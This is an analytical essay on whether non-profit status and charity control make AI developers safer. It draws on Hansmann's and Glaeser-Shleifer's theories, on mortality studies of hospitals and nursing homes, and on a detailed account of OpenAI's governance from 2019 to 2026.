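Most of what matters about developers does not depend on whether organisations can literally have motives. We can define an organisation's motive as the purposes its decisions reliably serve, given its charter, decision-makers, incentives and culture. Someone who thinks that only people have motives can accept this as shorthand for a pattern in what people do. A regulator who wants to predict how a developer will respond to a dangerous flaw needs to know that pattern, but doesn't need a theory of group minds. Some organisations may have no motive in this sense, because their decisions serve whichever internal faction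 prevailed most recently.

The disagreement matters more when people want to blame someone. If the committee's model causes a disaster, the victims' families may resent the attitude that put them at risk. But two of the three members wanted to delay, and all three may have voted honestly. If only individuals have attitudes, it is hard to say whose attitude the families should resent, except perhaps the attitude of whoever designed or kept the voting rule. This seems to me the best reason to take group agency seriously, though it is also a good reason to change the voting rule.

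### Mission, legal purpose, incentives and personal motives

People who talk about a developer's motive may mean its stated mission, its legal purpose, the incentives of those who run it, or its researchers' reasons for working there. These can easily differ.

A stated mission is a public description of what the organisation is for. It may be sincere, but it is easy to write and can stay on the website long after everyone has stopped consulting it. A legal purpose is what the charter obliges or permits the directors to pursue, and in a public benefit corporation (PBC) it leaves them a great deal of freedom.

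Decision-makers' incentives are what they stand to gain or lose from a decision, including pay, shares, their jobs and their standing among colleagues. Directors who believe in the mission may still know that investors will replace them if they delay a product. Incentives differ from motives, since people sometimes act against their own interests, but they are a fair guide to what an organisation will do after its founders have gone.

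Researchers may join a developer because they fear what AI could do, because the problems are interesting or because the pay is good. They don't usually decide what to release, but they can refuse some work, warn outsiders or leave, and a developer that needs them has to take notice.

Hospitals show that the personal motives of staff may count for little when others make the decisions. McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, surveyed bedside nurses in ten American states. At for-profit hospitals, 71% said staffing levels were unsafe, compared with a still worrying 54% at non-profit ones. Presumably the nurses at both kinds of hospital cared about their patients, but they did not set staffing levels.

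Evidence about one of these things is therefore weak evidence about the others. Interviews with idealistic researchers are little help in predicting what the directors will do when a delay would cost a billion dollars, nor does a charter help much in predicting what the researchers would refuse to build. If a company starts paying its staff in shares, their incentives change immediately, even though the mission and charter stay the same.

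### What the non-distribution constraint does

Non-profit status mainly changes an organisation's incentives, by banning it from paying out a surplus. Economists call this ban the non-distribution constraint. "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), by the lawyer and economist Henry Hansmann, proposed the leading theory of why anyone would want such a rule.

His explanation is what he called contract failure, where buyers can't properly judge or compare what they are paying for. Someone who pays for a parent's place in a nursing home can't see what happens there at night, and a patient who arrives at hospital in an ambulance can't compare prices. A provider could take the money and quietly give worse care. Managers of a non-profit have less reason to do this because they can't keep what they save, so buyers have some reason to prefer one. For-profit nursing homes, for example, evidently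 used more sedatives than non-profit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and families would find it hard to write a contract that ruled out their misuse.

Donors have a similar problem, since they pay for services that go to somebody else. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) argues that Hansmann was wrong to group donors and customers together. On Ellman's view, contract failure helps explain non-profits funded by donations, but non-profits that exist to serve their customers solve a different problem.

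Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, raise a further difficulty for the original theory. Non-profits also thrive in industries where customers can easily judge what they are getting. A charitable foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, for example. The theory is also less persuasive about colleges than it once was, because anyone can now look up detailed rankings. Hwang and Lund suggest that a purpose can do some of what shareholders do in an ordinary company, by directing managers, motivating staff who share it, and giving people who care about it a reason to object when managers stray from it.

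Their account fits some AI developers better than Hansmann's, since employees who joined to make AI safe may well notice a departure from that aim before any customer would. But Hwang and Lund recommend a purpose that is authentic and specific. "The long-term benefit of humanity", part of Anthropic's stated purpose, is not very specific, and two employees who disagreed about whether to release a model could both appeal to it.

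### The model of the selfish founder

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, built a simple mathematical model of Hansmann's idea to find out whether a completely selfish founder might choose to give up the profits.

In the model, a founder chooses between for-profit and non-profit status, sells one unit of a product at a price *P*, and only then chooses its quality, *q*. Producing it costs *c*(*q*), and each further improvement in quality costs more than the last. No court can check the quality, so the buyer cannot sue. The founder also suffers a non-financial loss, *b*, for each unit by which quality falls short of the best level, *Q*. This might be a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation.

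The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the money and so chooses the quality that maximises

*P* − *c*(*q*) − *b*(*Q* − *q*).

The head of a non-profit can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as a nicer office, longer holidays or a lighter workload. Since most people would rather have the cash, each unit of surplus is worth only a fraction *d* of a unit. The head of the non-profit therefore maximises

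*d*[*P* − *c*(*q*)] − *b*(*Q* − *q*).

The owner improves the product until the next unit of quality would cost more than *b*. The head of the non-profit continues until it would cost more than *b*/*d*, which is larger because *d* is less than 1. So the non-profit delivers higher quality, even though the two people have the same conscience.

Suppose that secretly cutting quality saves 100. The owner of a for-profit firm can keep all of it, but a non-profit manager can enjoy only 30 of it, as perks. If unease about cheating offsets 50 of the gain for either person, the owner still comes out ahead by 100 − 50 = 50 and cheats, while the manager would end up with 30 − 50 = −20 and does not.

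Now suppose the saving is 1,000 and everything else grows in proportion except the unease, which stays at 50. The owner gains 1,000 − 50 = 950 by cheating and the manager gains 300 − 50 = 250, so both cheat. With these numbers, neither cheats when the saving is below 50 and both cheat when it is above about 167, so the legal form changes what happens only between those amounts.

It matters that the manager's unease stayed at 50. If the larger saving came from a much worse deception, the manager might feel much worse about it. The danger arises when the money grows but the act feels the same, as when a product with a known flaw suddenly has ten times as many customers.

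The constraint also works only if the manager feels some unease about cheating. A manager who feels none will still cheat, because 30 is more than nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer make this explicit by assuming that cheating hurts the buyer, is profitable, and has some non-financial drawback for the manager. Non-profit status reduces the profit from cheating but doesn't change the non-financial drawback, so it can stop a manager with a weak conscience from cheating, but not a manager with none.

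This explains why a selfish person might found a non-profit. Suppose customers will pay 150 more if they trust the founder not to cut quality. If the non-profit has a surplus of 100, the founder gets perks worth 30. A for-profit firm would lose the 150 but save 100 by cutting quality, leaving a profit of 50, and the founder's unease about cutting quality would cancel that out. The founder therefore does better with the non-profit. But if the non-profit's surplus were 1,000, the founder would do better with a for-profit firm, which would be worth 900 to them, compared with 300 from the non-profit.

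Founding a non-profit is therefore not proof of altruism. Glaeser and Shleifer show that, under certain assumptions, founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose non-profit status, but the example works even for a founder who cares only a little. They also expect that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit, since large expected profits make the status less attractive. A developer that chose to be a non-profit when it expected to earn little has a strong reason to change status when its products start to sell.

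The commitment is therefore only as strong as the rules on abandoning it. If a founder could collect the higher price and then turn the non-profit into an ordinary company, customers would be foolish to pay extra. American law restricts what happens to a non-profit's money when it converts, and in 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer thought this made the promise "pretty credible", although they acknowledged some abuses.

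*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing against comparing a non-profit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit owner's. Each decides whether to cheat by comparing cheating with not cheating. Poor work takes less effort, so a non-profit manager can gain leisure from it. If customers can't tell good providers from bad ones, the price falls and both kinds of firm offer the lowest quality.

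The argument about effort is good. If cheating also gives the manager free time worth 25, the manager in the first example gains 30 + 25 − 50 = 5 and cheats. The objection to the comparison is weaker. The manager in Glaeser and Shleifer's model does compare cheating with not cheating, and refrains because of the unease. The critic needs to show that this unease is usually small, which can't be done with a model because it depends on what people are like.

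The example may also be too harsh on non-profits, because it assumes that the manager can enjoy 30% of any saving, however large. One person can take only so many holidays, and when Glaeser and Shleifer turn to donations, they assume that each additional perquisite is worth less than the one before. If perquisites could never be worth more than 45 to the manager, the manager would not cheat even for 1,000, because the unease would still be 50. How well non-profit status discourages cheating therefore depends largely on whether the people who run the organisation can find a use for money that they do not tire of.

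Soft incentives have another drawback. A non-profit's managers don't get rich by running it well, and no one can buy it to run it better. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, notes that non-profit managers answer only to a board, which seldom answers to anyone outside. He argues that non-profits therefore tend to turn into something like workers' cooperatives, and that competition in outside markets is the main check on this.

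### The evidence from hospitals and nursing homes

Health care is the best place to test the theory, because for-profit and non-profit providers treat similar patients and researchers can count the deaths. In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 15 studies of private American hospitals, covering some 38 million patients between 1982 and 1995. Pooling the 14 studies of adults, they found that the risk of death was 2.0% higher at for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at non-profit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. The one study of newborns found a larger difference of 9.5%.

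Two of the studies also adjusted for staffing, such as the proportion of nurses who were registered. The difference shrank from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other. That fits the idea that for-profit hospitals save money on staffing, which patients can't easily check.

The economist Brian Ferguson (2002) was unconvinced in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*, written for a Canadian Senate committee. He cites research from 1989 to 1995 in which for-profit hospitals had more nurses per patient in most years, and argues that these hospitals earned their higher margins by bringing in more revenue, not by cutting costs. He calls the idea that non-profits were immune to pressure from investors "nothing but a pleasant fantasy", since they borrowed heavily and a hospital can skip a dividend more easily than a bond payment.

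Ferguson's most damaging evidence is a study by the economist Mark Duggan. When California began paying hospitals extra to treat certain uninsured patients, for-profit and non-profit hospitals alike took in more of those patients and left other uninsured people to the public hospitals. Both added most of the new money to their financial investments, and neither spent it on better care for the poor. Duggan concluded that the non-profits were no more altruistic than the for-profits.

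The evidence is more consistent for nursing homes, where residents are often too frail to complain and moving to another home is hard. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant comparisons favoured non-profits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three. Non-profit homes had more or better-qualified staff, by about 11%, and 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which develop when a patient stays in one position for too long. They also did slightly better on the use of physical restraints and on official inspections, but those differences could have been due to chance.

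More recent findings are mostly similar. McHugh and colleagues compared 143 for-profit with 798 non-profit hospitals, using 2024 data on more than a million older patients. The 30-day death rate at the for-profits was 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. The researchers attribute 40% to 45% of these differences to staffing. However, they measured staffing by nurses' own opinions of whether their workload was safe. The data also cover a single point in time, so they can't show what would happen if a hospital changed ownership.

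In *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 205,079 people who entered Australian care homes and matched residents with similar health and backgrounds. During their first year, residents of for-profit homes died at a 13% higher rate than those in non-profit homes in cities, and at a 17% higher rate in regional areas. There was no difference in remote areas. The two groups did not differ significantly in emergency visits or unplanned hospital admissions in any area.

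The study's results for government homes are hard to explain by profit alone. These homes have no owners to enrich, but in regional areas their residents died at a rate 20% higher than those in non-profit homes. Either something besides the absence of profit helps the non-profits, or the matching missed some differences between the residents.

Researchers cannot randomly assign patients to hospitals or owners for long enough to settle the matter, so all of these comparisons may reflect differences in which patients go where. For example, *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares about 366,000 kidney dialysis patients at for-profit centres with 34,000 at non-profit ones. Before adjustment, the non-profit patients had 5% fewer hospital admissions. The difference disappeared after adjustment for factors such as region and whether the patient had seen a kidney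 specialist before starting dialysis. However, the adjusted comparison covers only about 277,000 of the 400,000 patients, so the change in the sample may have contributed.

*Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* also reports similar death rates for patients who started treatment between 1998 and 2003. The for-profit centres did well on some routine measures, such as how much waste the treatment removed from the blood. But fewer of their patients were on the waiting list for a transplant, which would end the need for dialysis. This is roughly what Glaeser and Shleifer would expect, since competition and regular testing can protect the kinds of quality that people measure but leave the temptation to skimp on other kinds.

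Patient selection can also hide harm. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examined American nursing homes owned by private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them at a profit. These homes took in healthier patients than others did, so a simple comparison would have made them look safer than they were. After correcting for this selection, the study found that private-equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. It drew on more than 7 million patients, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*. Many other nursing homes are also for-profit, so this is evidence that the strength of the profit incentive matters as well as the legal form.

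Results also depend on which deaths researchers count. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26% against 6.53%), though more were readmitted within 30 days. McHugh and colleagues included deaths after discharge, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an older Illinois study in which for-profit homes had 3% lower mortality. The researchers counted only deaths inside the home, and thought for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

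Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014) examined nine systematic reviews in *Does Ownership Matter?*. According to *Comparing public and private providers*, they found that mortality and payments were both higher at for-profit providers than at non-profit ones, but found no significant difference in other measures of quality or in efficiency.

I think the evidence shows a real but modest advantage for non-profits in nursing homes, a smaller and less certain one in hospitals, and perhaps none in dialysis. Glaeser and Shleifer would add that their theory is about the kinds of quality that are hardest to measure, which the studies miss. That may be true, but differences nobody has observed give the theory little support. These findings are also averages, so someone choosing a nursing home would learn more by asking about its staffing than by asking who owns it.

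### Third parties, prestige and power

Among the main AI developers, only the OpenAI Foundation is subject to a non-distribution constraint. Non-profit status can therefore affect safety at OpenAI only through the Foundation's power over the company, and it has no direct effect at Anthropic.

Even a wholly non-profit developer would differ from a nursing home in who gets hurt. Hansmann's theory is about people who choose to give an organisation money, and an organisation that reassures them gets more customers or larger donations. But if somebody uses an AI model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have paid the developer anything. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder accepts the constraint because customers will pay more for quality they can trust, but customers have little reason to pay more for the safety of strangers. Some would pay more for a model with fewer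 safeguards. A developer that served those customers faithfully would meet Hansmann's standards for a good provider while endangering everyone else.

A defender of non-profits could rightly reply that the constraint works in the same way whoever the victim is, but it may well be weaker when the victims are unknown people who will probably come to no harm. A manager who would gain 30 by removing a safeguard will leave it in place if their unease about removing it is equivalent to a loss of 50, but not if it is equivalent to a loss of only 20. Reputation is also less of a constraint if nobody can trace the harm back to the developer. The evidence from the Californian hospitals is discouraging here, because the non-profits were as ready as the others to leave unprofitable patients to someone else.

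Donors are a more promising source of protection. People who give to the Red Cross are paying to help strangers, and a donor who gave money for safe AI would also want the developer to protect strangers. But donors have this influence only if the developer needs their money. Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies that donors give less as an organisation finds other income, because their gifts then make less difference to how it behaves. A developer that raises billions from investors and customers has little reason to fear losing its donors.

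The other limit is that the constraint makes money less useful to the people in charge, but not prestige or power. Suppose that releasing a model without proper tests would bring in 100, of which the manager of a non-profit can enjoy 30, and that being first would also bring the manager fame worth 40. If the manager's unease about the release amounts to 50, the manager gains 20 overall and releases the model.

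Money and ambition are also harder to separate in AI than in a nursing home. I said that a manager might tire of perquisites, but Glaeser and Shleifer count anything that improves employees' working lives as a perquisite, and they mention that hospital doctors may want profits spent on research. For an AI researcher, the obvious perquisite is a larger computer for training the next model. A researcher who would have spent the cash on that anyway loses almost nothing by being unable to take it home. If every 100 saved is worth 90 to the manager in this form, the manager in the original example gains 90 − 50 = 40 by cheating, nearly as much as the owner does.

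## OpenAI: a company controlled by a charity

OpenAI is the only major AI developer that a charity controls, so it offers the best test so far of whether a charity can hold a company to a mission. The charity has had the legal power to do so since 2019, when OpenAI first took money from investors. Its directors have fully used that power once, in November 2023, when they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they gave in and agreed to reinstate him within five days. Since then, two state attorneys general have done more than the directors to keep the charity in control.

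### The founding promise and the profit cap

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI as a research charity in 2015. Their founding announcement promised to advance AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*). The founders reasoned that researchers who owed nothing to investors could concentrate on doing good.

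The promise helped OpenAI hire leading researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist. Musk put in $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies that such a promise becomes less attractive once an organisation can raise far more money without it.

OpenAI's directors decided that donations would never pay for their plans. In 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary, moved all the staff into it and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the charity's directors controlled the subsidiary completely. A cap limited what investors and employees could earn from it, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

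Feldman and colleagues put the cap at 100 times the sum invested. An investor who paid $10 million for 1% of the profits could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the company paid out $50 billion over its lifetime, the investor's 1% would be $500 million and the cap would make no difference. If it paid out $500 billion, the 1% would be $5 billion, of which the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get $4 billion.

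The cap was meant for profits larger than any company had ever made, which OpenAI's directors thought it might earn if it succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. One journalist complained that a cap so high "might as well not exist", which would be a fair criticism if OpenAI were an ordinary company. The cap did little to weaken the profit motive in the meantime, because an investor who can multiply their money by 100 wants growth about as much as one who faces no limit.

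The subsidiary's operating agreement said that the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted in Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). A notice advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which by 2023 had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary, probably did not see its investment that way.

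### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the charity's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Brockman, who chaired the board; Altman, the chief executive; and Sutskever. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

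On paper, OpenAI's board had about as much freedom to put a mission first as a board can have. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the directors apparently owed them no duty and held little or no equity in the subsidiary. The directors could dismiss the chief executive or even close the business if they thought the mission required it.

At noon the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

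Fried and Reiter collect the press reports about the directors' reasons. Some directors apparently thought that Altman was commercialising products too fast and telling them too little about it. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal friction may also have played a part.

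It matters which reason was decisive. Any company's directors might want to dismiss a chief executive who misled them, so if the problem was candour, the charity acted much as an ordinary board would have. Only a board with a mission would dismiss a successful chief executive for selling a popular product too quickly. The directors explained so little that employees who might have sympathised with the second reason had almost no information to judge it by.

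Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning of Altman's removal. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI but privately pressed for his return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director seems to have been legally right, and investors had received notice that they could lose everything.

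On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman, together with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

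The board gave in on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. He regained his board seat the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to meetings.

Microsoft's offer explains why the employees' threat worked. It meant that 700 people could carry on the same research under the same boss, leaving the charity with a company that had hardly any staff. Otherwise they would have had to find new jobs, probably at several different companies, and many might have decided to stay. The directors had all the legal power they needed over OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes the winning side as a powerful "investor-supplier" and an "irreplaceable labor force".

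Whether profit defeated the mission is less clear. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back because they stood to gain from OpenAI's growth. Others may have been loyal to him, or may have thought that destroying OpenAI would give the lead to developers who cared less about safety. Any of these motives could have led an employee to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show which was most common. If many employees were worried about safety, the episode was partly a dispute over what the mission required, and the side with more employees won.

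Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can do too much as well as too little, and they think OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left the board, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. The first two results plainly followed from Altman's dismissal. Sutskever's and Murati's departures are weaker evidence, because both happened in 2024 and either might have happened anyway.

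### The plan to give up control

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt if it did not restructure. That December it announced a plan to convert the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no profit cap. The charity would own a significant share but would no longer control the company.

A year after Altman's return, OpenAI was proposing to end the charity's control of the company, which the previous directors had used against him. "Not for Private Gain", an open letter by AI researchers, legal scholars and others, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to ensure that the charity kept control. The Delaware Department of Justice had begun its own review in October 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control. In a letter to the California attorney general that month,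 OpenAI (2025) still maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

The final arrangement took effect in October 2025. It lies somewhere between the old structure and the abandoned plan.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The charity | Other shareholders | The charity |
| Limit on investors' returns | 100 times the investment | None | None |
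| Charity's financial claim | Everything above the caps | A minority of the shares | 26% of the shares, and possibly more later |
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | A balance of interests | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on other matters |

The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The other shareholders' only power over the board is to remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, which takes two-thirds of their votes, and they cannot choose the replacements.

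The charter also goes further than Delaware's usual balancing rule for PBCs. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider the mission alone and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors are not liable to shareholders for obeying this rule. This protects a director who wants to delay a dangerous model, but does less to restrain one who wants to release it and sincerely thinks the danger is small.

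Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also lend the Foundation staff, research and technology without charge, and if the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

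The two attorneys general can check on all this. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of mission, a change of control, or any weakening of its Class N rights. He can meet some of the Foundation's directors twice a year and the company's senior staff every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

One weakness is that the Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N stock, and the agreement entitles the attorney general to notice of a loss of control but gives him no explicit veto. To stop it, he would have to go to court or rely on his general powers over charities. The other weakness is that he has interests of his own. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions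 he won, alongside the priority for safety. Having bargained to keep a large employer in California, he has some reason not to drive it away.

### What the charity gave up

The Foundation received 26% of the company in exchange for its right to everything above the caps. The company was then worth about $500 billion, and the stake about $130 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half the shares. Most of the old claim's value lay in the possibility that AGI would earn trillions, and Mowshowitz thought the charity should not sell that cheaply.

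OpenAI responds that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company would then be worth over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The warrant therefore restores part of the old claim if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for, but outsiders can't tell how large a part without knowing the warrant's exact terms.

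OpenAI said it was removing the caps because they suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort" but not one with "many great AGI companies", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but if such profits were unlikely, the caps would seldom have applied and investors would have lost little by keeping them. Investors made their money conditional on a new structure, which suggests that they thought enormous profits were still possible.

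### The word "safely"

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax filing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) sets out OpenAI's wording in each filing. In the early filings, OpenAI promised to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly, but it had dropped the promise of openness by 2020. In the filing for 2022, it changed its mission to building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, published in November 2025, says only that OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

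The word "safely" was in the mission for only two years of filings, although every earlier filing had mentioned safe AI somewhere. The phrase about financial return had been there since the beginning and disappeared when "safely" did.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, first noticed the change. He takes it as a signal that OpenAI now puts profit above safety, and argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for something their mission does not mention. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal". Fried thinks the removal is "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps its veto (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

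Fried is right that a veto matters more than the word "safely" in a tax filing. But the company's charter gives Ebrahim a better argument than the filing does. The charter's main stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It adds that the company "may also" support efforts to develop AGI safely, which makes that support optional. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, but the mission does not require them to put safety first. A director could therefore stay within the rule while arguing that releasing a somewhat risky model early would benefit humanity more than waiting. That argument would have been harder to make if the mission had included "safely".

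### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity and enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. He wanted well over $100 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* and other reports.

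On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to The American Bazaar. Its lawyers also argued on the merits that Musk's donations came without conditions, that he had supported commercial structures while he was still involved, and that a non-profit could not have raised enough capital. The jury never had to decide whether these arguments on the merits were true.

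Musk wrote after the verdict that Altman and Brockman had obviously stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The verdict neither supports that claim nor clears them, because the winning argument was that Musk could have complained years earlier. That argument depends more on how visible OpenAI's change was than on whether it was lawful.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh explains that appeals over time limits rarely succeed because the rule is usually clear. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Unless Musk wins his appeal, the attorneys general remain best placed to make a court examine whether OpenAI has kept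 to its charitable purpose.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation had 11 directors by the autumn of 2026, and nine of them were also directors of the company it is supposed to oversee. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September. The agreement with California gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who served only on its own board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics of the company published about a year after the agreement, calls his appointment the bare minimum and says it may have been a public-relations move, because it came soon after a serious safety incident.

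Even the critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfies the agreement, though its reference to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the non-profit) could be read as requiring OpenAI to move someone already on both boards rather than recruit an eleventh person. Whatever the timing implies about OpenAI's motives, the appointment also put a specialist in AI safety on a board that had recently added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both also sit on the company's board.

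OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is planning. A separate board might learn of a decision too late to change it, which is what the board dismissed in 2023 had complained about.

The drawback is that most of the Foundation's directors supervise themselves. On safety questions, they at least have the same legal duty in both roles. On other matters, they must serve the mission as Foundation directors but balance it against shareholders' interests as company directors. These matters might include how much free computing the Foundation should demand from the company, or whether the Foundation should sell its shares. They also decide who sits on the company's board, so nine of the 11 vote on their own seats. The California agreement requires them to take annual training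 on their two sets of duties, which is a modest remedy for a conflict this large.

Some directors have a further conflict. Documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that OpenAI's leaders owned parts of companies that do business with it, and *OpenAI Report Card* lists three examples:

- About two months after the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in it.
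- OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is also one of OpenAI's business partners.

In all, Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that dealt with OpenAI. The critics call this self-dealing, but the evidence they list does not establish that. OpenAI might well have wanted Cerebras's chips regardless of who owned its shares, and directors with an interest in a contract can leave the decision to others. Still, Altman's holdings show a limit of non-profit status. The non-distribution constraint stops the Foundation from paying its surplus to him, and he has reportedly taken no shares in the new company, but he can still gain when OpenAI makes one of his other companies more valuable by buying from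 it. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, to look into his dealings.

### $167 billion in shares and $41 million in grants

When the restructuring took effect, Altman said he hoped the Foundation would become "the biggest nonprofit ever" (MLex, *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval*, 2025). By one measure it is already the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

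During 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 of the roughly $167 billion it held at the end of the year.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its new shares only in late October and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Grants are also a poor measure of whether the Foundation is serving its mission. The critics of the 2024 plan feared that the charity would become a rich grant-maker with no say over the technology. The Foundation would do more of what its founders promised by making the company's models much safer, without making any grants, than by giving away billions and letting the company do as it liked.

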